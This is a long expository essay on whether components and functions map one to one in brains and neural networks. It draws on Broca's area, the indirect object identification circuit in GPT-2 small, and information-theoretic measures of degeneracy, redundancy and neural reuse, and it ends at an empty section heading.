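# Why components and behaviours do not map one to one, and what this means for explanation by localisation

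## What it means to locate a behaviour in a part

Explaining a behaviour by localisation means naming the part of a system that produces it and saying what that part does. Neuroscientists have explained speech, movement and memory this way since the nineteenth century, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now do the same for the outputs of language models. The simplest version assumes a one-to-one mapping between parts and functions. Brains and artificial networks often lack such a mapping, because one part serves several functions or several different parts can each serve the same one. How much this weakens a localisation claim depends on what the claim asserts.

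### Two claims of the same form

In 1839 a thirty-year-old Frenchman named Leborgne suddenly lost the ability to speak and entered the Bicêtre hospital. He stayed there for 21 years, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* In 1861 he saw the surgeon Paul Broca for gangrene. The only word he could say was "tan", and after his death Broca found damage in the third fold of the frontal lobe. Another patient, Lelong, who could say only a few words, also had damage towards the front of the brain. Both men could still understand speech. *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language* (Tremblay and Brambati, 2024) reports that Broca thought the region converted words into a code for articulating them. It has been called "Broca's area" ever since.

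The claim about a language model concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences that name two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the model has to name the person who receives something. They traced the model's success to 26 of its attention heads, small units that move information from one token to another, and assigned a role to each group of heads. For instance, the heads nearest the output copy a name into it. The task remains in use as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses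 it because the right answer is a single token and the experimenter can vary the names, places and sentence pattern.

Each claim is about a part (a fold of cortex, a set of heads), something the whole system does (speaking, ending the sentence with the right name), and what the part contributes to it (turning words into articulation, copying a name). The evidence for both claims comes from comparing what the system does when the part is intact with what it does when the part is damaged or altered. Broca had to rely on damage caused by disease, whereas Wang and colleagues could choose what to alter.

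### Component, function and behaviour

A component is a part identified by its structure, such as a brain region or an attention head. A behaviour is what the whole system does on a stated set of inputs or in a stated task. The function of a component is what it contributes to a behaviour. Speaking, for example, is a behaviour of a person, and a region of cortex only contributes to it. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, a 2022 review, similarly describes mainstream neuroscientists as using a level of computation to map an organism's abilities onto specific brain networks. That level corresponds to function, which is the easiest of the three to overlook.

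If experimenters name a region's function after the task they used, the label will change with the next task, even though the tissue and its wiring stay the same. For example, an experimenter might ask people to name pictures, see a region respond and call it the picture-naming area. Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, calls this style of reasoning task-bound functional analysis. Rathkopf argues that it cannot explain why a nervous system has the structure it has, because the functions it identifies depend on temporary features of the environment.

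*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so changing the dataset changes the behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI) using sentences built from 15 templates, on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name only 0.7% of the time. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name (such as "Mary had a good day"), the figure rose to 23.4%. The behaviour they had located was therefore success on sentences of a certain pattern, which is much narrower than a general ability to identify indirect objects.

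Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use "localisation" in a narrow sense, to mean finding which parts of a network matter to a behaviour, whatever those parts compute. A localisation-based explanation has to identify the parts and also say what they compute.

### Decomposition and localisation as a strategy

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, treat localisation as a way of doing research. As Ylikoski explains in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, researchers break the system into component parts (structural decomposition) and its task into simpler operations (functional decomposition). A localisation is then a hypothesis that a certain part carries out a certain operation. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend the same procedure for neural networks, arguing that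 training, like evolution, produces an organisation that nobody designed.

Bechtel and Richardson call the procedure a heuristic, by which they mean that it is efficient but can fail, and that it fails predictably when its assumptions are false. Its main assumption is what the economist Herbert Simon called near decomposability, meaning that the properties of a subsystem's components depend more on interactions within the subsystem than on interactions between subsystems. When that assumption is false, studying one piece at a time will mislead, and Ylikoski grants that people may then be unable to understand the system at all.

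The crudest hypothesis is direct localisation, which assigns a whole capacity to a single component, such as a "speech centre". Even when it is true, it explains little, because it identifies where the effect comes from but not how the component produces it. Complex localisation divides the capacity into parts and assigns them separately. For example, Wang and colleagues split the IOI task into three steps (find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, output the one that remains) and assigned each step to different heads.

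A first localisation is a starting point for revision. If it fails, the researcher has either divided the task wrongly or not divided it far enough. Researchers learn more when a simple hypothesis fails than when a complicated one does, because it is easier to see what went wrong.

The same has happened with Broca's area. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues studied 134 people with strokes in the left frontal lobe (*Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, 2021). Only damage to white matter near the arcuate fasciculus, a nearby bundle of fibres, predicted speech problems lasting beyond three months; damage to Broca's area itself did not improve the prediction. Pracar, Biondo and colleagues mapped the tissue lost in at least 80% of 39 patients with chronic Broca's aphasia (*The neuroanatomy of Broca's aphasia*, 2025). It covered 95.7% of one part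 of the insula, a neighbouring region, and no more than 3.5% of any subdivision of Broca's area.

Views of what Broca's area does have also changed. Tremblay and Brambati point out that it has no connection to the descending motor pathways, so it cannot control articulation directly. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions*, a meta-analysis of 4,325 brain stimulation sites, found that the points where a current stopped speech clustered further back, in the precentral gyrus. Even so, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues do not dispute the area's role in normal speech, and their patients had had months to recover. *Revisiting a 150-year-old conundrum on the role of Broca's area* (Ivanova, Riès and Llorens, 2025) describes it as part of several networks, some for language and some for cognitive control in general.

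If researchers treat every failed localisation as a reason to try a finer one, no single failure can count against the strategy. Ylikoski accepts that repeated failure should make researchers doubt near decomposability, but does not say how much failure would be enough, and thinks cognitive neuroscience is too young to have reached that point.

### From Gall to circuits

Until the end of the eighteenth century, scientists thought the cortex was an undifferentiated organ involved in everything a person did. Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician, proposed instead that each part had a speciality, but he also believed, mistakenly, that the shape of the skull reveals these specialities. Broca's cases led scientists to take the general idea seriously. In 1874 Carl Wernicke added another area, for comprehension, and a tract joining it to Broca's area. *Language and language disorders* records that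 by the later 1870s the neurologist David Ferrier could write that thousands of cases had confirmed Broca's findings. The American psychologist Karl Lashley argued against localisation. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes an experiment in which he taught 19 rats a maze, destroyed between 14 and 50% of the cortex, and tested what they remembered. He concluded that brain functions must be spread across the whole cortex. Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, gives the two principles that Lashley drew from such work in 1929: equipotentiality, by which any area of cortex serves learning and memory as well as any other, and the law of mass action, by which the effect of an injury on the learning of some habits depends on its size and not on its position. Positron emission tomography (1975) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (1991), which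 map blood flow in living people, renewed support for localisation, and by the end of the century it was the dominant approach. Around 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues applied it to artificial networks. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, they traced the neurons that respond to curves back through five layers and some 50,000 parameters, then set the weights of a copy by hand and found that it responded to images in much the same way.

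### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, and the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each position. The vector starts as the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. Every later part of the model takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and each layer affects the next only through it.

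GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and it "attends" to the positions with large weights. It then takes content from those positions, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One pair of learned matrices determines where the head attends, and another determines what it adds to the stream. The MLP block works on each position separately. It computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, passes each sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a mixture of the results back in. Each of these intermediate units is called a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit,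 for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

In the IOI account, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass this signal to the name mover heads, which therefore attend less to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through these heads' matrices alone. The same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

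### Ablation, patching and circuit discovery

In ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, the researcher removes a component's contribution and reruns the model. The obvious way is to set the activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts rely on the component's usual average value. They instead replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but erases the information about which name appears twice. A third option is to substitute the component's value on another input. A loss of performance after ablation is hard to interpret, because the removal also changes how the rest of the network behaves.

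In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and recomputes everything downstream. If the output changes, the component carried information about the difference between the inputs. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to a chosen path, such as the direct one from a head to the logits.

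With these tools, a researcher can search for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that reproduces the network's performance on a task to a stated degree. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first identifying the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on towards the input. They measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of this difference remained.

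That is a strong result with two large gaps. A complete circuit should respond as the full model does when both lose the same heads, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09. The experiments also left the MLP blocks intact. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so the 26 heads do the task only when most of the rest of the model is in place.

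Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much revising a localisation improved it. They studied induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If "Nathan" has already appeared, for example, they help the model predict "athan" after the token "N". On the standard account, such a head uses the tokens themselves and the output of one earlier head that records which token came before. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, this hypothesis explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions. Expanding the hypothesis to include information that reached them through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%.

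### Three commitments

People who argue over localisation often have different claims in mind. In *Functional Localization in Flux*, McCaffrey (2025) observes that the two camps in neuroscience disagree about what localisation commits anyone to and what would count as evidence against it. McCaffrey separates three tenets of localisation. In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) pair each tenet with its opposite, and they doubt all three for much of the human brain.

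| Tenet | What it asserts | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Structural specialisation | A part has one function | Neural reuse: a part serves several |
| Localisation of function | A function has one place | Degeneracy: different structures can support it |
| Intrinsicality | A part's function does not depend on context | Contextualism: it varies with the surroundings and the state of the network |

Specialisation and localisation of function can fail independently. If one region does three things that no other region does, only specialisation fails. If two regions each do the same single thing, only localisation fails. Intrinsicality is harder to separate from specialisation, because a part whose function changes with context has more than one function across all contexts. But a part can have several functions and keep them all in every context.

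Bechtel and Richardson's strategy does not need all three. On Ylikoski's account, a complex localisation can spread over several regions, and a region can perform the same operation in many different processes. The strategy does require that researchers can study components separately and understand their functions in isolation, which is close to intrinsicality. Evidence that a region takes part in many tasks is therefore evidence against a "speech centre" but not against the strategy, provided that the region performs the same operation each time. It can be hard to tell whether a component does this, as with the induction heads in GPT-2 small. Elsewhere these heads continue repeated patterns, but in the IOI circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. Whether this is a second function or a new use of the first depends on how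 finely one describes a function.

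## One-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-one: definitions and measures

Before we can count the functions of an induction head, we have to decide what counts as a function, and the same goes for components. A mapping therefore starts from a set of components and a set of functions. It is a relation that pairs a component with a function if the component can perform that function. We can picture it as a grid with a row for each component, a column for each function and a mark for each pair.

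### Four kinds of mapping

The mapping from components to functions can be shown in a grid with a row for each component, a column for each function, and a mark where a component can perform a function. In a one-to-one mapping, every row and every column has exactly one mark. If a row has several marks, that component has several functions and the mapping is one-to-many. If a column has several marks, several components can perform that function and the mapping is many-to-one. If both occur, the mapping is many-to-many.

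Biologists use other names for these mappings. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, call the one-to-many case multifunctionality. They divide the many-to-one case into redundancy, where the components are structurally identical, and degeneracy, where they differ. They also list four other names for degeneracy, including "functional redundancy". Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, note that some researchers use "redundancy" and "degeneracy" interchangeably, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which one a paper is about.

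In a one-to-many mapping, a component is not specialised for one behaviour, while in a many-to-one mapping, a behaviour is not localised to one component. Either can occur without the other, so a region's response during twenty tasks is not evidence that another region could replace it, and a patient's recovery after losing a region is not evidence that the region had more than one function.

However, the number of components and functions listed can force the two kinds of failure to occur together. Suppose a grid has three components and three functions, and every component and every function has at least one mark. If there are only three marks, the mapping is one-to-one. A fourth mark gives one component a second function and one function a second component, so neither kind of failure can occur alone.

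### One system or several

A many-to-one claim can describe one system at one time, one system over time, or several systems. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. Both options are available at the same time. A stroke patient who regains speech may instead have used one set of regions before the stroke and another after it, without both sets ever being available at once. Two people may each have a single region for a function, but in different places.

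Noble and colleagues count recovery after damage, variation within a person and variation between people all as evidence for degeneracy, but these have different consequences for localisation. If the region that supports a behaviour changed after a stroke, each localisation is right for its own period. If a person can currently do a task with either hand, naming only one hand leaves out part of the explanation. If the region differs between people, a localisation that is right for one person may be wrong for another.

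One-to-many claims are ambiguous in the same way. Noble and colleagues mention a gene variant that produces different traits in two individuals because their other genes differ, but the variant may have only one effect within each individual.

### Turning the grid into probabilities

A mark shows that a component can perform a function, but not how often it does. To include frequency, let C be the component at work on a given occasion and F the function it performs, and let p(c, f) be the share of occasions on which component c performs function f. The mapping can then be measured using entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. In bits, entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the variable's value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

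Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable when the other is known:

H(F|C) = −Σ p(c, f) log₂ p(f|c)

H(C|F) = −Σ p(c, f) log₂ p(c|f)

H(F|C) measures how far the mapping is one-to-many, and is zero when knowing the component is always enough to identify the function. H(C|F) measures how far it is many-to-one, and is zero when knowing the function is always enough to identify the component. Both are zero only when the mapping is one-to-one, at least among the components and functions that occur.

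Suppose a researcher observes a system on 16 occasions and records which component did what:

| | f1 | f2 | f3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| c2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| c3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |

Component c1 is active on 4 of the 16 occasions, and f1 and f2 are then equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the function. Components c2 and c3 leave none, because they only perform f3. So H(F|C) = 4/16 × 1 = 0.25 bits. Function f3 occurs on the other 12 occasions, and c2 and c3 are then equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the component. Functions f1 and f2 leave none, because only c1 performs them. So H(C|F) = 12/16 × 1 = 0.75 bits. This system departs from one-to-one mostly by being many-to-one.

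A third quantity, mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The entropy of F is 1.061 bits. Subtracting the 0.25 bits that remain once C is known gives I(C;F) = 0.811 bits. Starting from the entropy of C and subtracting what remains once F is known gives the same answer.

The two conditional entropies depend on how often each component performs each function. If c1 performed f1 and f2 six times each, and c2 and c3 performed f3 only twice each, the marks in the grid would be the same but the two entropies would swap values. The experimenter's choice of tasks therefore partly determines the result.

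Combining data from several systems can also mislead. Suppose that region A handles speech and region B handles music in one person, and the roles are reversed in another. Both conditional entropies are zero for each person. If a researcher combines equal amounts of data from both people without recording which person each observation came from, each conditional entropy rises to 1 bit. The pooled data look many-to-many, although the mapping is one-to-one in each person.

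A more serious limitation is that H(C|F) reflects only what components did, whereas a many-to-one mapping concerns what they can do. If c3 is a backup that takes over only when c2 fails, it will never appear in records from a healthy system, so H(C|F) will miss it. To find the backup, a researcher has to interfere with the system.

### Degeneracy and redundancy under perturbation

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed measures in 1999 that rely on such interference. They consider a system X of n elements and an output O. The researcher injects random noise into a subset of the elements and calculates the mutual information between that subset and the output, written MI. The researcher repeats this for every subset of every size, then combines the results:

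Redundancy = (sum of MI for each element alone) − (MI for all elements together)

Degeneracy = sum over subset sizes k of [average MI for subsets of size k − (k/n) × MI for all elements together]

If the elements act independently, half of them will carry half the information about the output. Degeneracy measures how much more information subsets carry than this proportional share.

In a simple example, three switches control lamps. Moving a switch toggles every lamp connected to it, as with the two switches on a staircase. Noise sets a switch to up or down at random.

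| Wiring | MI, one switch | MI, two switches | MI, all three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch has its own lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All switches control one lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Switches 1 and 2 control one lamp; 2 and 3 control another | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the single lamp, degeneracy is (1 − 1/3) + (1 − 2/3) + (1 − 1) = 1 bit. The two-lamp wiring has the same degeneracy but half the redundancy, because its switches overlap in what they control but are not interchangeable. *Degeneracy*, a review of robustness and evolvability in biology, similarly describes degenerate components as both functionally redundant and functionally independent. It also reports that when Tononi, Sporns and Edelman increased degeneracy in model neural networks, complexity always rose sharply too.

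Neither formula includes structure, so replacing one of the switches with a motion sensor that had the same effect on the lamps would not change any of the numbers. "Degeneracy" also requires the elements to differ in structure, which the researcher has to establish separately.

The measures are also hard to compute. Albert and colleagues point out that a network of 100 elements can be split into two groups in roughly 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and that the redundancy formula gives a total without identifying which elements are redundant. Kocaoglu and Alexander tested the degeneracy measure on simulated networks of ten on-off nodes. At first, cutting connections appeared to increase degeneracy. They suspected that isolated nodes, whose output never changed, were being counted as robust. When they gave every node a 5% chance of flipping at random, degeneracy was lowest in the networks with every connection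 cut, as expected. Some individual simulations still gave negative values, which have no clear biological meaning.

Researchers also disagree about what redundancy is. *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* explains that mutual information alone cannot show whether several sources provide the same information, different information, or information available only from their combination. Partial information decomposition tries to separate these contributions, but *Shannon invariants* (2025) reports that several competing versions exist and that the full calculation is infeasible for more than a handful of variables. *What Is Redundancy?* distinguishes inputs that are interchangeable for predicting an output from inputs that share information with each other, and argues that only shared information belongs in such a decomposition. By that standard,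 three independently set switches have no redundancy, even when they all control one lamp and the 1999 formula gives 2 bits.

### Degeneracy as uncertainty about causes

Sajid and colleagues define both terms within active inference, a theory in which the brain holds a model of how hidden causes produce its sensations and uses it to perceive and act. The brain starts with prior beliefs P(s) about the possible causes s. After an outcome, it updates them to posterior beliefs Q(s). Degeneracy is the entropy of the posterior beliefs: the more causes that could equally well have produced the outcome, the higher it is. Redundancy is how far the beliefs had to move from prior to posterior:

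Redundancy = E_Q[−ln P(s)] − E_Q[−ln Q(s)] = cost − degeneracy

E_Q means the average under the posterior beliefs. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose someone thinks either hand is equally likely to lift a cup, then learns only that the cup has been lifted. Their beliefs stay at 50:50, so degeneracy is 0.69 nats and redundancy is zero. If they see the right hand lift it, degeneracy falls to zero and redundancy rises to 0.69 nats. If they had been 90% sure beforehand that it would be the right hand, redundancy would be 0.11 nats.

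Sajid and colleagues call the mapping from causes to outcomes "many-to-one" and, in brackets, "injective". "Injective" is a slip, because an injective mapping never sends two causes to the same outcome.

Degeneracy, as Sajid and colleagues define it, is closely related to H(C|F). In the 16-occasion example, let the components be the causes and the functions the outcomes, and let the beliefs match the observed frequencies. After f3, c2 and c3 are equally likely causes, so degeneracy is 1 bit. After f1 or f2, it is zero. Average degeneracy is 0.75 bits, which equals H(C|F). Average redundancy is 0.811 bits, which equals the mutual information, so in this example redundancy measures how much knowing the function reduces uncertainty about the component behind it.

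The two approaches relate degeneracy and redundancy differently. In the 1999 measures they can rise together, as they do when three separate lamps become one. In active inference, when the cost is fixed, one can rise only if the other falls.

Definitions of degeneracy can also give conflicting results about damage. Sajid and colleagues simulated subjects who had to repeat a word they heard, then lesioned connections in the subjects' models. Lesioning two kinds of connection lowered the accuracy term from −0.08 to −8.02 nats, but raised degeneracy from 1.34 to 4.30 and redundancy from 1.75 to 11.92. The subjects had become less certain about the causes of what they heard and had gained no new ways to do the task. High degeneracy in this sense is therefore not evidence that a system can survive damage, which is what biologists usually want the concept to explain.

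In a related simulation, the model could represent the spoken word "red" in two ways, as the colour or as the past tense of "read". When the unneeded second option was removed, redundancy fell from 5.63 to 1.75 nats and degeneracy fell from 1.98 to 1.34. Some of the fall may be due to learning, because the higher figures are averages over 500 trials of learning, while the lower ones come from 10 trials by subjects who had already learned the task.

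Sajid and colleagues also argue that anatomical connections alone do not determine either quantity, because both depend on the outcome and on what the brain expected. To estimate them, a researcher would need to measure activity across the whole system.

### Causal specificity

In 2010 the philosopher James Woodward distinguished two ways in which a cause can be specific to its effect. One is its range of influence, meaning how many different states of the effect someone can produce by changing the cause. A dimmer has a wider range of influence over a lamp than an on-off switch does. The other is how close the relation comes to being one to one, where the cause has no other effects and the effect has no other causes.

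A one-to-one mapping between components and functions meets that second ideal. Altering a component changes its function and nothing else, and a change in the function must come from that component. In a one-to-many mapping, altering a component has side effects. In a many-to-one mapping, a change in the function could have come from several components, and another component may compensate for a lesion. Woodward does not conclude that specific causes matter more. Smoking, for example, is a particularly good target for intervention because it has many effects, nearly all of them bad.

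In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues measure specificity as the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the effect. Interventions are needed to rule out a third factor driving both. They also show that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

Bourrat's *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* argues that mutual information captures only the range of influence. Bourrat imagines two strains of bacteria. In one, a gene has two variants, one of which confers resistance to an antibiotic. In the other, the gene has four variants, two of which confer resistance. If all variants are equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit in both strains, even though only the two-variant strain has a one-to-one relation. Bourrat therefore adds the two conditional entropies,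 a sum known as variation of information. It is zero for the two-variant strain and 1 bit for the four-variant strain.

In the 16-occasion example, the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 bit. The sum shows how far the mapping is from one-to-one but not the direction in which it fails, so for localisation it is better to report the two entropies separately. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) keeps such differences apart by using a separate measure for each of three ways in which cause and effect can ideally correspond.

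### The same system, listed differently

All these numbers depend on what counts as one component or one function. The table below changes only these definitions and uses the same 16 occasions each time.

| How the lists change | One-to-many (bits) | Many-to-one (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.811 |
| c2 and c3 count as one component | 0.25 | 0 | 0.811 |
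| f1 and f2 count as one function | 0 | 0.75 | 0.811 |
| Both of these changes | 0 | 0 | 0.811 |
| c2 counts as two parts, each used three times | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.811 |
| c1 and c2 count as one component | 0.857 | 0.75 | 0.204 |
| All components count as one | 1.061 | 0 | 0 |

Two mergers make the mapping one-to-one, although nothing in the system has changed. Merging the wrong components makes the mapping more one-to-many and loses most of the information about function. Low entropies are also not enough to show that a list is good. If everything counts as one component with one function, both entropies are zero, but the mutual information is also zero, so the localisation is uninformative.

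Relisting a cause's states can also change which of two causes is closer to one-to-one with an effect. Bourrat compares the DNA sequence and the enzyme that copies it as causes of the RNA that a cell makes. He divides the variation of information between each cause and the RNA by their joint entropy, so that causes with different numbers of states are comparable. By this measure, the enzyme is slightly closer to one-to-one when there are eight equally likely DNA sequences, but the DNA is closer when there are sixteen.

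To avoid an arbitrary choice, one could keep the mutual information as high as possible and then choose the lists with the least entropy. (Descriptions can also be compared by their effective information, which treats every state of the cause as equally likely.) For the 16 occasions, this rule selects both mergers and makes the mapping one-to-one. Bourrat accepts the rule for a single experiment but not for comparisons between systems. In the strain with four gene variants, it would merge the two that confer resistance into one state and the two that do not into another. A single mutation would then be an intervention in one strain but not always in the other, so researchers could no longer compare the effects of mutations in the two strains.

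## One component with several functions

A row with several marks in the grid means that one component takes part in several tasks. The component may perform different operations in different tasks, perform a single operation that several tasks need, or supply something that every task depends on, as a power supply does in a computer. People call all three cases "multifunctional", but the cases have different consequences for localisation.

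### Several operations, reuse and shared support

A printer that also scans performs several operations. A sorting routine performs only one, even when one program uses it to order emails by date and another reuses it to order songs by title. A power supply provides shared support. If it fails, a computer stops playing music, but playing music is not the supply's function.

Reuse weakens a localisation claim the least. "This routine sorts lists" is still correct however many programs use the routine. If a component has several operations, a researcher also has to find out when it performs each one. If a component provides shared support, localising a behaviour to it is uninformative, because the same component would appear in the explanation of every behaviour.

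In a grid whose columns are tasks, all three produce a row full of marks, so counting tasks is not enough to tell them apart. If the columns are operations, only a component with several operations has more than one mark. Knowing how the component's output depends on its input, and which tasks fail without it, helps distinguish the three.

| Kind | Relation between input and output | Effect of removing the component |
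|---|---|---|
| Several operations | Differs between tasks | Tasks fail in different ways |
| Reuse | The same in every task | Tasks that need the operation fail |
| Shared support | The same in every task, and unrelated to what the task asks for | Almost every task fails |

A vague enough description can make several operations look like one. For instance, printing and scanning are both "transferring images", and "finding an earlier occurrence of this token" might cover both jobs that induction heads do in GPT-2 small. A general description is useful if it predicts what the component will do in an untested task.

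### Pleiotropy

Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic if it affects several traits. In phenylketonuria, a fault in one gene disables an enzyme that converts the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. Without treatment, phenylalanine builds up and damages the developing brain. People with the condition also tend to have pale skin and hair, because the body makes pigment from tyrosine. The enzyme performs one operation that has several consequences, so this is a case of reuse.

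Genes can also be pleiotropic for other reasons. In ducks, a single gene codes for a protein that acts as an enzyme in many tissues and as a transparent structural material in the lens of the eye, which are two different operations. The genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, provide shared support. They affect nearly every trait because no cell can live without the enzyme. A geneticist who counted only the affected traits would put all of these genes in one category.

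### Counting the tasks of a brain region

Neuroscientists have made the same kind of count for brain regions. Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, reviewed 1,469 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) experiments in eleven task domains, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning. A typical region of cortex was active in nine of the eleven domains. Broca's area, for example, responds when people prepare movements, recognise actions and imitate them, as well as when they use language.

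Each experiment subtracted the activity during a control task from the activity during the task of interest. This should cancel out activity in regions that both tasks need equally, and so remove most shared support, but perhaps not all of it. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, point out that a task often demands more attention than its control, and that this difference is hard to separate from the effects of the task itself. A region that responds to effort could therefore show up in many domains.

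Anderson explains the counts by reuse. On this view, each local circuit has a fixed low-level "working", which evolution and development put to many "uses" because adapting an existing circuit takes fewer resources than building a new one. If so, older regions should serve more domains because they have been available for longer. Anderson assumed that regions at the back of the brain are older, while admitting that this is an oversimplification. These regions did serve more domains, but their position explained only about 10% of the variation.

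A better argument for fixed workings is based on distance. Long connections take more material and energy than short ones, so if every circuit could learn any operation, the most efficient layout would keep the circuits for each ability close together. In Anderson's data, language used more widely scattered regions than vision or attention did. A recently evolved ability such as language would have this layout if it had to recruit circuits with the right workings wherever they were. The argument is indirect, since it depends on which layouts evolution would have favoured, but unlike the counts, it bears on whether a region has one operation or several.

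Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, turned the counts into an index. It runs from 0, for a region active in only one domain, to 1, for a region equally active in all eleven. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, give the results for 1,138 tasks at two scales:

| Division of the brain | Average index | Average number of tasks | Average number of domains |
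|---|---|---|---|
| 78 large anatomical regions | 0.70 | 95 | 9 |
| 595 small regions (of 1,054) that were active in at least five experiments | 0.52 | Just over 10 | 5 |

The small regions look more specialised, partly because there is less data on them. Ten experiments drawn at random from eleven equally common domains would cover only about seven domains, even for a region with no preference. The rest of the difference may arise because large regions contain smaller parts with different profiles. Even so, a small region that is active in five domains is far from having a single task.

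Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, extended this approach to whole networks. They described each region by its tendency to be active in the various domains, rather than by a task label, and compared the profiles of regions within each network. Some networks consisted of regions with similar profiles, while others combined quite different regions. One therefore cannot reliably infer what a region does from the network it belongs to.

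If many domains use the same regions, something else must distinguish them. Anderson and Penner-Wilger describe an analysis of 1,127 tasks in ten domains that treated two regions as connected if they were active together more often than chance would predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two domains was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for connections. Random networks of the same size gave 0.50 and 0.14. On average, then, two domains share fewer connections but slightly more regions than chance would predict. This fits the idea that the brain combines the same parts in different ways. It would also fit the idea that a region's operation changes depending on which other regions are active with it, so it does not show whether each region has one operation or several.

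To settle that, someone has to say what the operation is. Anderson and Penner-Wilger tried this for a small area in the left precentral gyrus that is active both when people sense which finger is which and when they think about numbers. They searched 2,603 imaging studies and found 80 tasks that activated it, of which 60 involved cognition, 11 action, 7 perception and 2 emotion. Many of these tasks required people to generate items, hold back a response or keep things in order. The researchers looked for an operation that all the tasks could use, and ordered storage was among the candidates. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they derived it from the tasks it is meant to explain. It would have more support if it correctly predicted which new tasks activate the area.

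Researchers have linked the hippocampus to many functions that sound very different, including episodic memory, navigation, imagining scenes and detecting novelty. Genon and colleagues call these "behavioral functions" and distinguish them from the region's "operation-function", the computation it contributes to all of them. They expect most of a region's behavioural functions to share such a computation, but accept that nobody observes it directly. For most brain regions, researchers are still assuming that the same computation is reused across functions.

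Learning to read is a case in which a new use changes an old one. *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) describes a study in which faces activated the lower temporal cortex equally on both sides of the brain in people who could not read, but more strongly on the right in readers, apparently because reading had taken over some of the territory on the left. A sorting routine still orders songs just as well when another program starts using it for emails, but if two uses compete for brain tissue, at least some of that tissue has probably changed what it does. A localisation made before the person learned to read may therefore no longer hold.

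### Braille and the visual cortex

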